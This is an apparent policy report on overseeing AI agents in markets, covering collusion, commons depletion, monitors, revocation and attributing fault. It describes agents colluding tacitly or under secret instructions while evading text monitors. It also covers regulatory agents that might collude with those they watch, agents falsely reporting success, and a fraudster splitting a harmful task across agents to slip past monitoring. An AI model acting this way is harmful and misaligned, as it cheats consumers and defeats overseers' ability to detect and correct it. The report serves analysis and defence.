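*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most studies of pricing algorithms cover only two sellers, although theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion gets harder with more. In a simple textbook model, a seller who undercuts the others takes the whole market for one round, after which prices fall to cost. Collusion among *n* sellers then requires a discount factor *δ* of at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten. The experiments are therefore most worrying for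 markets with few sellers, such as specialised hardware.

### Evidence from German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market involves older pricing software, not language models. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. They couldn't see which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden shifts in a station's behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to competitors.

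A station might also have bought the software because its market was already changing. To separate the software's effect from other causes, the researchers used decisions by the brands' headquarters, which affected many stations at once.

They found that margins rose in local markets with two stations if both had adopted the software, but not if only one had. A 2020 version of their paper put the increase at 28% and found that it began about a year after both stations adopted the software. If the software had simply helped each station set better prices, a station that adopted it alone should also have benefited. The delay also suggests that the programs took time to learn not to undercut each other.

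This is strong evidence that pricing software can weaken competition. But the researchers could not inspect the programs, so they could not tell whether each had learned separately or whether, for example, both stations had bought the same supplier's product.

### Agents that use up a shared resource

In the GovSim experiments, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, agents make less money by pursuing their own interests than they would by cooperating. In the best-known version, five agents fish in the same lake. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules. The lake holds up to 100 fish. Each month, the agents take their catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to that limit. If fewer than five are left, the stock collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

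If each agent takes 10 fish from a full lake, 50 remain and the lake is full again the next month, so the group can catch 600 fish in a year. If each agent tries to take 11, the lake starts the following months with 90, 70 and 30 fish, and the agents empty it in the fourth month after catching only 195.

An agent can still gain by taking more. One extra fish today means two fewer for the group next month. If the five agents share that loss equally, the agent that took the extra fish loses only 0.4 of a fish. An agent that maximises its own catch may therefore damage the lake while doing exactly what its user asked.

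Piatti and colleagues found that even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when the researchers told them what would happen if everyone took as much as they were about to. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that the larger closed models survived more often. If reasoning is the main problem, developers may solve much of it by building better models.

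Better reasoning may not be enough, though. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), which applies the same problem to a shared energy supply, cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation. Some capable models failed to coordinate even when they would have lost nothing by doing so.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (September 2026) extends GovSim by letting five agents who manage a fishery propose rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule could penalise large catches, move fish between agents or remove an agent from the group. In the harshest setting, the fishery could not feed all five. The agents readily drafted rules that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them.

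People would probably also hesitate to vote for such a rule, so the agents' hesitation supports giving some decisions to a body outside the group without showing that the agents were foolish. A regulator that knew how many fish were in the lake could give each company a quota, and no company would have to agree to its own exclusion. But the experiments don't show how well agents would cooperate when different companies run them on different models, since many GovSim studies use one model for the whole group.

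### What is known about agents that all react at once

In an essay for SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies conflict and arms control, Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva use the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. Interactions between high-frequency trading programs contributed to a 15-minute crash in the US stock market, which they say cost about $1 trillion.

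The crash shows that automated systems from different companies can make a market unstable within minutes. But share prices recovered most of their losses the same day, so most of the $1 trillion fall in market value was temporary. The crash is also an imperfect example of harm without fault, because Navinder Sarao, a British trader, later pleaded guilty to offences that included placing fake orders that day.

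The essay gives no example of language-model agents crashing a market. Such agents may well react alike, because many companies use the same few models. In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, every model favoured the first proposal it received. That shared bias doesn't show that agents would crash a market, and the example of consumers' agents all leaving one energy retailer on the same day is still conjecture.

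A regulator could reduce that risk before anyone proves it is serious. If the agents of 30,000 households all check energy prices at seven each morning, the cheapest retailer may gain 30,000 customers in a day. If the agents spread their checks evenly over a month, the retailer gains about 1,000 a day and has time to adjust. No household has a reason to arrange this by itself, but each would lose very little if a regulator required it.

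### What competition authorities can do

The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes four routes to collusion through pricing software, based on work by the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke:

- Competitors agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement, as two online poster sellers did on Amazon in a 2016 CMA case.
- Competitors exchange confidential information through a shared pricing tool.
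- Each company's software reacts so predictably to its rivals that competition weakens.
- Advanced AI systems with instructions to maximise profit learn to coordinate, although no person intended it.

The CMA can use UK competition law against agreements like the poster sellers', and companies can also break the law by exchanging information through a shared tool. In March 2026 the CMA began investigating whether the hotel chains Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a pricing tool run by CoStar, which is also under investigation, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*.

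The law is less useful against software that just adapts to rivals' prices, because it prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between businesses. The CMA can instead investigate the whole market, which it says may allow it to remedy coordination without establishing whether the companies reached an understanding. It could perhaps restrict how sellers' agents use competitors' prices. Germany gave its competition authority a broadly similar power in 2023.

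The CMA also runs its own searches for collusion, using machine learning and AI agents alongside older methods. It offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels and leniency to companies that report their own involvement. These incentives work best when an employee knows about an agreement, and there may be no such employee if two agents have learned not to undercut each other.

The CMA suggests that companies test how a pricing agent responds to different prompts and explicitly instruct it not to collude. Fish and colleagues' results suggest that wording can make a difference. But a company that adds such an instruction may give up profits that its competitors keep, which is a reason to make the precaution compulsory.

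The CMA's consumer-law guidance on AI agents does not cover how they behave towards competitors. When Meta launched its Muse assistant in the UK in November, the CMA (2026) again focused on consumer protection, requiring clear information and fair terms. A retailer could follow all this advice and still have a pricing agent that never undercuts its rivals.

The CMA can also give a very large technology company "strategic market status" under a 2024 law and set rules for its conduct. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and consumer markets* reports that regulators are considering whether these powers could apply to networks of AI agents. The CMA could then use them against a marketplace operator that benefits from collusion. *Institutional AI* describes research on how a platform and its sellers can each learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents without agreeing to do so. It would make little sense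 to rely on the platform to police this.

### Sector regulators and a shared incident-response body

A regulator that knows one industry well may understand a problem sooner than a competition authority. An energy regulator could stagger the times when agents switch retailers, and a water regulator could limit how much each company's agent draws from a river. They could also set these rules in advance, whereas a competition authority usually waits until it suspects a problem.

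Agents work across industries. An agent that switches a household's energy retailer, shares its usage data and pays a deposit falls under three areas of regulation. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* notes that agents can trigger duties under data protection, competition, financial services and online safety law at the same time, which exposes gaps between regulators. The UK's four digital regulators already coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, but coordination does not by itself determine who should order a pause.

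A shared incident-response body could help when problems spread faster than a regulator can investigate them. Cybersecurity has a precedent. In November 1988, a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted thousands of computers on the early internet, and administrators had trouble sharing information about it. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency set up a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University to take reports and help organisations respond.

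A similar body for agents could collect reports from companies, marketplaces and developers, spot a spreading attack and warn everyone else. It would need a contact at each company who could suspend an agent at any hour. Companies would also need some assurance that the body would not publish their trade secrets or pass every report to a regulator.

Such a body would do little about price collusion, because companies seldom report something that makes them money. It would be more useful against malicious instructions and sudden market swings, which can hurt the companies themselves.

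| Who could act | While the harm continues | Afterwards | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition authority with evidence of an illegal agreement | Order urgent changes during an investigation | Fine the companies | Tacit collusion may involve no agreement |
| Competition authority using a market investigation | Collect evidence | Order changes to how the market works | The investigation takes a long time |
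| Sector regulator | Enforce limits that it set in advance | Penalise companies that ignored them | It covers only its own industry |
| Incident-response body | Warn companies and coordinate their response | Share lessons | It can't force anyone to act |

### SIPRI's proposals for international governance

Beyond commerce, Boulanin and colleagues imagine one state's agents attacking a network while another state's defend it. If each side's agents learn that aggression works, they could escalate a conflict that neither government intended and that no national regulator could deal with alone.

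The SIPRI essay argues that developers already have safeguards, such as automatic monitors that alert a person when an agent passes a threshold, but mostly use them on their own agents. No framework requires or enables developers to test how their agents behave with other developers' agents. The essay therefore proposes neutral test environments for models from different companies. The International Telecommunication Union, the international network of AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, could coordinate the work.

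These tests would address a weakness in the current evidence, since Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that the mix of agents matters. They would also be a lot of work. With ten models, there are 55 possible markets with two sellers and 220 with three, counting those in which sellers share a model, and each new version of a model adds more. The testers would probably have to choose the combinations that are common in practice.

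The essay also recommends giving every agent a unique ID, developing protocols for communication between agents and controlling access to the networks they use. "Regulatory agents" could monitor other agents, although Boulanin and colleagues warn that they might collude with the agents they watch. The essay's longer-term proposal is a "social contract" of behavioural norms for agents. It also calls on governments and companies to consider whether to use agents at all in sensitive areas such as defence and the life sciences.

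These ideas are sensible, but they mostly aim to prevent problems. The essay does not name an international body that could order companies in several countries to stop their agents during an emergency.

### Whether an authority would know enough and act in time

Critics can reasonably doubt that a public authority would help much during an incident. It does not receive the agents' messages and cannot see their instructions without asking for them. By the time it has collected the evidence, the agents may be running on different models.

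Pricing agents can act much faster than a regulator can investigate. The language models in Fish and colleagues' experiment played 300 rounds. Agents that changed prices every hour would finish that many in less than two weeks, while a UK market investigation can normally take up to 18 months. If the customers in a market would pay £200 million a year at competitive prices and collusion adds 5%, they would pay an extra £15 million over those 18 months.

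Better data would help, but the German petrol study shows that it isn't enough. Since 2013, German stations have had to report price changes almost immediately to a unit of the country's competition authority, and the researchers relied on that data. Margins rose even though the authority could see every price. To intervene, it would also have needed a way to recognise the pattern and a legal basis for acting on it.

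Borders make enforcement harder. A British buyer may use a US marketplace to deal with a supplier in Singapore whose agent runs on servers in Ireland. A competition authority can often act against foreign companies whose conduct harms its own market, but it may have trouble getting evidence or collecting a fine.

Defenders reply that an authority does not have to watch every agent or stop it directly. It can require marketplaces to look for suspicious price patterns, developers to test their models for collusion, and companies to keep a working way to suspend their agents. Financial regulators already rely on exchanges to halt trading automatically. An authority can also act against a foreign supplier through companies in its jurisdiction, for example by ordering a domestic marketplace to suspend the supplier's agent.

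This reply makes an authority more practical, but also makes it dependent on the companies it regulates. A marketplace that earns commission on every sale may set its alarm threshold so high that the alarm never goes off. The authority would need the power to inspect the alarm, test it with simulated agents and penalise an operator that disabled it.

### Punishing collusion and stopping it

The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its annual turnover for breaking competition law. The fine is meant to make companies more careful in future, but it does not by itself repay buyers what they were overcharged. If the agents colluded only tacitly, there may be no breach to punish. A market investigation could still change how the companies compete, but it does not lead to a fine for past behaviour.

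To stop collusion while it continues, the authority needs less proof of intent but a more reliable sign that something is wrong. Prices that rise together are a poor sign on their own, because every server supplier may raise its price on the same day if memory chips become more expensive. An automatic rule would have to compare prices with costs, which suppliers regard as confidential. The CMA can order urgent changes before it finishes a competition investigation if they are needed to prevent significant damage, but it must first have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.

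A pause also works better for some harms than for others. It stops the damage if agents are emptying a fishery or rushing between energy retailers, but if sellers' agents have settled on a high price, freezing that price prolongs the harm.

A one-way limit would avoid this problem by restricting price increases while letting agents cut prices freely. Austria introduced a similar rule in 2011, allowing petrol stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon, but to cut them at any time. A marketplace could apply such a limit to sellers' agents after an alarm, and lift it once the sellers had shown that their costs had gone up. Some sellers might set higher prices in advance in case they needed them later.

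## Who can see the danger, and who can stop it in time

A marketplace can apply a one-way price limit only after an alarm, so someone must first notice that prices are rising for the wrong reason. Each of the six approaches assumes that a particular party will notice trouble and can act before harm is done. Researchers have begun to measure how realistic those assumptions are.

### What each party would miss

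Take the server purchase again, and suppose the developer of the purchasing agent's model hosts it. Different parties would notice different problems.

| What goes wrong | Buying firm (deployer) | Developer | Marketplace operator (platform) | Payment companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds a limit that the manager has lowered | Can notice, if its software compares the price with the new limit | Misses it, because the new limit is in the firm's own system | Misses it | Miss it, unless the card has the same limit |
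| The sales agent lies about its stock | Reads the claim but cannot check it | Reads the claim but cannot check it | Can check it only with the supplier's records | Learn of it only if the buyer disputes the payment |
| The supplier tricks fifty buyers in the same way | Sees one slightly odd deal | Sees the deals of buyers that use its model | Can see all fifty | See a cluster of disputes weeks later |
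| The agents move the deal to another site | Can see the new connection | Can see the link in the messages | Sees the conversation stop | See a payment to an unfamiliar seller |
| Sellers' agents keep prices high | Sees a few high quotes | Sees little, unless it also supplies the sellers' models | Sees every price but not the sellers' costs | See the totals but not the items |

The payment companies know the least about the deal, but they can see a supplier's card payments from every marketplace where it sells, so they might spot a fraudster that one operator has already expelled. Only the supplier can reliably catch the false stock claim, and it may not want to. A2A hides each agent's workings from the other by design. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) lists the resulting problems with diagnosis, auditing and liability as the protocol's main open issue.

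*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit these blind spots by splitting a harmful job between several agents. For example, a fraudster's agent could ask one company's agent for the names of a supplier's accounts staff, a second company's agent for the supplier's payment dates and a third company's agent for an invoice template. Each request would look ordinary on its own. Each company can monitor only the agents it controls, so watching its own agent more closely wouldn't solve the problem.

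### Catching a failure while it happens

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues for automated monitors that follow an agent as it works and either stop it or call a person when something looks wrong. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, wants the strength of the monitoring to depend on how much harm a failure could do, how easily someone could reverse it, and how much freedom the agent has to choose its tools and remember earlier sessions.

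By this standard, the purchasing agent needs little supervision when it reads a catalogue but a lot when it makes a payment. Partnership on AI counts financial transactions as irreversible, which is about right for bank transfers but too strict for card payments. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm people with alarms or miss serious failures.

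Current monitors give only moderately useful early warning. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored monitors at four points during recorded agent runs. A score of 1 means a monitor always ranks a run that will fail as riskier than one that will succeed, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The monitors scored between 0.53 and 0.82 on coding tasks, but only 0.54 to 0.65 on simulated customer service for airlines and shops, which is closer to negotiation than coding is.

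Specialised training helps a monitor catch mistakes in time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a small model to decide after every step whether a group of agents should continue or stop. They showed it pairs of records that were identical except that one ended just before the decisive mistake and the other ended with it. The model beat much larger general-purpose models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by up to 19.9% on the main measure. But it could read the whole group's work, whereas a monitor at the buying firm would see only one side of the negotiation.

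A monitor can also track a model's internal activity. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents that stopped before finishing a task but still gave a fluent, polite reply. A monitor that measured how much the model's internal activity differed from that in successful runs scored 0.79, while one that compared the text scored 0.55. Another language model, asked whether each run had failed, classified 99% of them as failures.

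Only the company running a model can read its internal activity. This is usually the developer, or the deployer if it has downloaded the model. A marketplace operator can watch far more deals, but it normally sees only the text the agents exchange.

For some failures, though, a simple check on the text works well. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested a lightweight monitor on 2,823 runs. Earlier versions of the monitor caught at most 14% of badly formatted messages, but one that also checked the messages' content caught 90%. The monitor still missed agents that quietly gave up, although a basic check on whether the task was complete caught all seven such cases. A marketplace operator could run checks like these without access to anyone's model.

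### Collusion that leaves no trace in the messages

Text is a much less reliable guide when agents are hiding something. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, set up committees of three to eight agents that discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. Some agents had secret instructions to push the group towards the worse option.

The study's best monitor based on the agents' public positions caught 5% of collusion attempts before the vote, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. One reason is that in 57% of attempts, no colluding agent publicly argued for the chosen option. After the vote, a rule based only on the votes could identify successful collusion almost perfectly, but by then the decision had been made.

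A monitor that read the agents' internal activity caught 45% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate. Mohsin and Rahman trained it on agents that had all received the same invitation to collude and had freely chosen whether to join. They had found that other internal monitors mainly detected whether an agent had been told to collude, and had trouble recognising agents that refused. Such a monitor would be a poor safeguard against pricing agents that collude without being told to.

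The experiment weakens the case for relying on a platform to read agents' messages, although it involved a committee vote, and a market operator can also study prices. Using the better monitor on a marketplace would require internal access to the models of several competing sellers, which no party in the server purchase has.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if unsafe dealings are rare. Suppose a marketplace handles 1,000,000 dealings a day, of which 100 are unsafe, and its monitor catches 95% of the unsafe dealings and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. Each day the monitor would flag 95 unsafe dealings and 9,999 safe ones.

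| | Unsafe dealings | Safe dealings |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Monitor raises an alarm | 95 | 9,999 |
| Monitor stays silent | 5 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or fewer than 1 in 100. In general, if *p* is the share of dealings that are unsafe, *d* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is:

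*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Better detection would barely help here, because catching every unsafe interaction would add only five correct alarms to the 95. To make half the alarms correct, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

Monitors have performed worse in tests than these assumptions imply. Naagarajan and Streif set their monitor to flag 10% of successful runs. At that setting, 1 in 4 of its alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, but only about 1 in 17 if 1% failed. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms from mainstream safety monitors were false. The share of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary trade, where unsafe dealings are likely to be rarer than in a safety test.

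### What an alarm should trigger

In this example, there are about 105 false alarms for every correct one, so an automatic response is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 105 times as much harm in an unsafe dealing as it causes in a safe one. If making an agent recheck its spending limit costs 10 cents, the check needs to save only about $11 per unsafe dealing. If holding an order costs an honest buyer and seller $50, the hold needs to save about $5,300.

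An alarm would sound every nine seconds on average, so the operator could not sensibly halt the whole marketplace each time. But it could track the total number of alarms each day. If false alarms occur independently, that total will usually stay within about 200 of its average. If a new trick produced 1,000 extra unsafe dealings in a day, the monitor would raise about 950 extra alarms. This increase would be far larger than ordinary variation, so the operator could act on it even though most individual alarms were false.

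The platform has an advantage here, because a single buyer with a hundred dealings a day could not do this calculation. In practice, false alarms also come in clusters, for instance when an update changes how a popular model phrases its offers. The operator would have to rule out such causes before stopping trade.

People can't review every alarm either. At five minutes each, 10,094 alarms would take 841 hours, or a full working day for about 105 people. The reviewers would see so few real problems that they might start dismissing alarms without reading them. The OpenID Foundation, a nonprofit that writes standards for online identity, says in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) that users whose agents perform hundreds of actions likewise approve requests by reflex. It would rather have people set rules in advance about what an agent may do and when it must stop and ask.

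A second automated check could make human review manageable. If it kept 90% of the correct alarms and only 1% of the false ones, reviewers would receive about 86 correct alarms and 100 false ones. The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two language models reading the same transcript may both be misled by a confident tone. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that, for the same amount of human review, simple text classifiers caught four to eight times as many agents' false reports of success as the best language-model judge did.

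Reviewers also need to know what kind of problem they face, because a leaked password and a misread delivery date call for different responses. Language models are not yet reliable at identifying the type of problem. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tested them on records from five multi-agent systems, and at best they named the right type of fault 24.8% of the time.

### A spending limit that changes during the negotiation

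A program can detect the mistake in the server purchase without this kind of guesswork, because the firm has both numbers and the program can compare them. Suppose the purchasing agent reads its $20,000 limit on Monday, the manager cuts it to $10,000 on Tuesday, and the agent agrees to pay $18,500 on Wednesday. Three remedies could prevent or undo the purchase.

| Remedy | Who must supply it | What happens on Wednesday | When it fails |
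|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh check at commitment | The buying firm | The firm's software looks up the limit and blocks the acceptance | The software is faulty or reads an old copy of the limit |
| Revocation sent to the other side | The buying firm sends it; the supplier or marketplace must receive it and act | The supplier refuses the order because the agent's authority has ended | The notice arrives late, or the supplier ignores it |
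| Clearance period | The marketplace operator | The order waits, and the firm cancels it | Nobody at the firm checks before the period ends |

Reid and colleagues recommend the first and third remedies for this example. The fresh check is the obvious place to start because it is cheap and delays nobody, and the firm can install it without asking anyone. The manager could still change the limit again between the check and the acceptance, but that gap is perhaps a second, which is much better than two days.

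Revocation is more useful if the purchasing agent itself has gone wrong. An attacker who has taken over the agent might also have disabled the firm's check, but a supplier that knew the agent had lost its authority could still refuse the order. Notifying the supplier of the revocation could also help the firm legally, because a supplier that accepted an order after being notified would find it harder to argue that it reasonably believed the agent had authority.

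The firm would have to word the notice carefully, because telling the supplier that the limit was now $10,000 would reveal its maximum price during the negotiation. It could instead withdraw the agent's authority altogether and issue a new mandate once the agent had the right limit. It would also have to notify every supplier the agent was dealing with, so it would need an up-to-date list.

The marketplace could include a clearance period in its terms, which would give the firm a second chance to catch an error if the other remedies failed. The firm's software could compare each pending order with the current limit, so the manager wouldn't have to read them all. But a clearance period is an inefficient way to catch an error that one buyer could have prevented with a single lookup.

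### How revocation can travel between companies

Companies already have a technical standard for sending such notices about people's logins. Many websites let an employee sign in through the employer's identity system. According to IT Brief Australia's *OpenID launches first global standards for real-time security alerts* (2025), until recently these arrangements could not pass on security updates after the first login. If the employer dismissed someone, that person might stay logged in to an outside website for days or weeks.

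In September 2025 OpenID Foundation (2025) approved three standards to fix this. The Shared Signals Framework covers how one system delivers a security notice to another. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, or CAEP, defines notices about changes to a login session. A third standard covers notices about compromised accounts. Applied to the server purchase, the process would work roughly like this:

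1. The supplier's system subscribes to notices from the buying firm's identity system.
2. The manager withdraws the purchasing agent's authority.
3. The firm's identity system creates a signed notice that names the agent's session and says that the firm has revoked it. OpenID Foundation's *CAEP-Spec August 2025* (2025) defines a "session revoked" notice for this purpose.
4. The identity system sends the notice to the supplier immediately, or the supplier's system collects it the next time it asks for news.
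5. The supplier's system checks the signature, confirms receipt and ends the session.

The confirmation shows only that the notice arrived. The supplier still has to pass the notice to its sales software, or its sales agent will keep negotiating with an agent that has lost its authority.

Adoption is further along for human logins than for agents. Developers tested products against the finished standards in October 2025 (OpenID Foundation, *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP*, 2025), and slides from the open-source conference FOSDEM list Apple, Cisco, Google, IBM and Okta among the adopters. The OpenID Foundation is also writing a profile of the minimum features products need to work together, starting with revoked sessions and changed credentials. Its working group sent the draft back for changes in September 2026 (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed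 OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

AP2 does not require a supplier to check whether the user has changed a signed limit, and A2A leaves developers to decide how to revoke a permission. In its response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation said that revocation is weak in agent systems generally and that few mechanisms exist for establishing trust between agents in different organisations. It suggested shared signals as one way to pass security events between them.

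Many companies let agents use an employee's login, so they can't cut off the agent without locking out the employee too. The OpenID Foundation wants every agent to have its own identity, so that a company can switch off one agent without affecting people or other agents.

A simpler approach is to issue permissions that expire quickly. The foundation's members had seen agents with access tokens that lasted four months, and the foundation recommends tokens that last minutes for most tasks. With a five-minute token, the purchasing agent would have to renew it about 860 times during a three-day negotiation, which software can easily do. If the identity system looks up the current limit at each renewal, an out-of-date limit lasts at most five minutes.

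Short-lived permissions are harder to manage on the open internet. Reid and colleagues note that a credential's issuer cannot reliably announce that it is no longer valid when no central provider stays in contact with everyone who might check it. Issuers usually make credentials expire frequently instead, but Reid and colleagues think this is poorly suited to long-running agents.

### How US stock markets divide the work

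Stock markets have dealt with automated trading for decades. In the US, brokers must check each order before it reaches an exchange, and exchanges pause trading when prices move too far.

The broker's duty comes from a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, adopted in 2010. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have automatic controls that reject orders if they exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. It must apply these controls to its customers' orders as well as its own. These controls resemble the fresh check in the server purchase.

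Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, showed what can happen without such a check. On 1 August 2012 it began using new software, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. An old function on that server started sending orders without recognising that earlier ones had been filled. In 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

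The SEC's 2013 order against Knight describes a failure much like the stale spending limit. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any automatic control. Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty. The rule on pre-trade controls was already in force, so requiring a check does not guarantee that a company will install one that works.

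Exchanges handle problems that no single broker can see. If the S&P 500 stock index falls 7% in a day, US stock trading normally stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again at 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the day. Separate limits can pause an individual stock for five minutes. The exchange does not need to know whose program caused the fall or whether anyone was at fault.

Even a very short pause can work. During the flash crash of May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped trading in a major share-index future for five seconds, too little time for any person to review the situation. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

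Pauses can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that trade like shares. Critics argued that the pauses added to the confusion by making the funds harder to price. Exchange halts also didn't rescue Knight, which had to shut down its own system. The New York Stock Exchange later cancelled trades in only six of the affected stocks.

Under a similar split for agents, the deployer would have to check its own agent's orders, and the platform would have to watch for dangerous movements across the market. This fits the visibility table well, since the buying firm knows its spending limit and the marketplace operator sees everyone's prices. But the comparison fails in several ways.

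A program can check a stock order's price and quantity against a limit, but a negotiation may take days and include promises about delivery or inventory. Sudden price changes are also easier to measure for a company's shares, which are all the same, than for server orders, which can differ in model, warranty and delivery date. The marketplace has no price index like the S&P 500 to watch.

Stock exchanges also admit orders only through brokers that accept their rules, whereas a company can put an agent on the open internet without an intermediary of this kind. Exchanges coordinate their halts, but Reid and colleagues point out that no standards body has brought platform operators together to plan a joint halt, and that an operator might not have legal protection if it interrupted other companies' business. If one marketplace paused server sales, the agents could continue on another.

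### A test that could settle the question

Most of the monitoring experiments gave one monitor access to one system. To find out which party should intervene, researchers would need to compare monitors that each have only the information one party would have. They could run a trial marketplace with agents from several developers and plant known failures, including outdated limits, malicious instructions, false stock claims and coordinated price rises. One monitor would get the buying firm's logs, another the developer's data, a third the marketplace's messages and prices, a fourth the payment records, and a fifth all of this information.

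The researchers would set the same limit on false alarms for every monitor, then measure how much loss each one prevented before the supplier shipped the goods and how much legitimate trade it delayed. If the buying firm's monitor prevented most losses from outdated limits and the marketplace's monitor prevented most losses from price rises, that would support a division of responsibility like the one in stock markets. If monitoring worked well enough only with the combined records, companies would have to share data before any of them could intervene reliably.

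The planted failures would have to be realistic. When Zhao and colleagues edited records so that agents appeared to rely on outdated information, a rule that checked only for a side effect of the editing found every case. They did not count that test as evidence. The trial should also include innocent agents that look suspicious, such as those in Mohsin and Rahman's experiment that were told to collude and refused.

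To be 95% confident that a monitor wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 safe interactions, researchers would need a trial with about 30,000 safe interactions and no false alarms. Even a trial that large, if its failures are planted, can't measure how common unsafe interactions are in real marketplaces, which largely determines whether automatic halts make sense. Marketplaces would have to let auditors estimate that from a random sample of real interactions. If 1 in 10,000 is unsafe, a sample of 30,000 would contain about three unsafe interactions.

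## Whether fault can be proved across company boundaries

An auditor who finds three unsafe interactions in a sample of 30,000 still has to work out who caused each one. A marketplace can pause trade without knowing who was at fault, but a court, an arbitrator or a card network that makes the party at fault pay needs attribution, meaning proof of which agent, and which company behind it, caused the loss.

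### Why the record breaks between companies

In the data-centre example, Y's agent mistook Z's average power figure for a maximum. X's log contains the plan that Y sent, Y's contains Z's figure, and Z's contains a correct answer to a question. X cannot see that Y's agent misread the figure, and may not know that Z took part. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain, in which each company can log what its own agents do but nobody can join the logs together.

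Even if all three companies handed over their logs, an investigator might struggle to match them. Y and Z might number their tasks differently, their clocks might be out of sync, and one might keep whole messages while the other keeps summaries. Each company also has a reason to delete entries that suggest it was at fault, and an outsider usually can't tell whether someone has edited an ordinary log. *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats missing and detached logs as normal in agent deployments.

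The investigator may also be unable to trace an agent to a company. A commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents, but Reid and colleagues point out that self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer. The tenant with the damaged equipment might then have nobody to sue, even if the log is complete.

### How well software can name the culprit

Researchers have mostly studied an easier version of the problem, in which all the agents belong to one system. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The task is to name the agent that made the decisive mistake and the step at which it happened.

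A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let *F*(*τ*) be 1 if a run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let *τ*′ be the same run with one mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The mistake is decisive if:

*F*(*τ*) = 1 and *F*(*τ*′) = 0

If a run has several decisive mistakes, the benchmark counts the earliest one. Three experts spent 84 hours marking the failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers, so the benchmark's reference answers are partly a matter of judgement. The best language model results in 2025 were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% in identifying the step where the mistake happened.

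Methods have improved a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a model map which steps used information from earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. This method identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When failures and the right step in 52.7%. The same model scored 62.5% and 17.9% when it read the whole log at once, so the method seems to account for most of the progress on finding the step.

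Deng and colleagues did even better on a sample from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, correctly identifying the agent at fault in 85.4% of cases and the step in 80.3%. But *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro was built by planting one controlled error in each of a set of successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed. Every run therefore has a known culprit, which may not be true of a real dispute.

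Another method, from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), suits the data-centre example well. It checks both where each agent's information came from and how the agent used it. In one case, a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, and the next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy. Y's agent made the same kind of mistake with Z's power figure. Across five sets of failures totalling 1,228 runs, the method identified the agent at fault with 66.8% accuracy on average, and the step with 57.6%. Tracing information alone gave mixed results, but checking its use as well raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets where the paper compared the two approaches.

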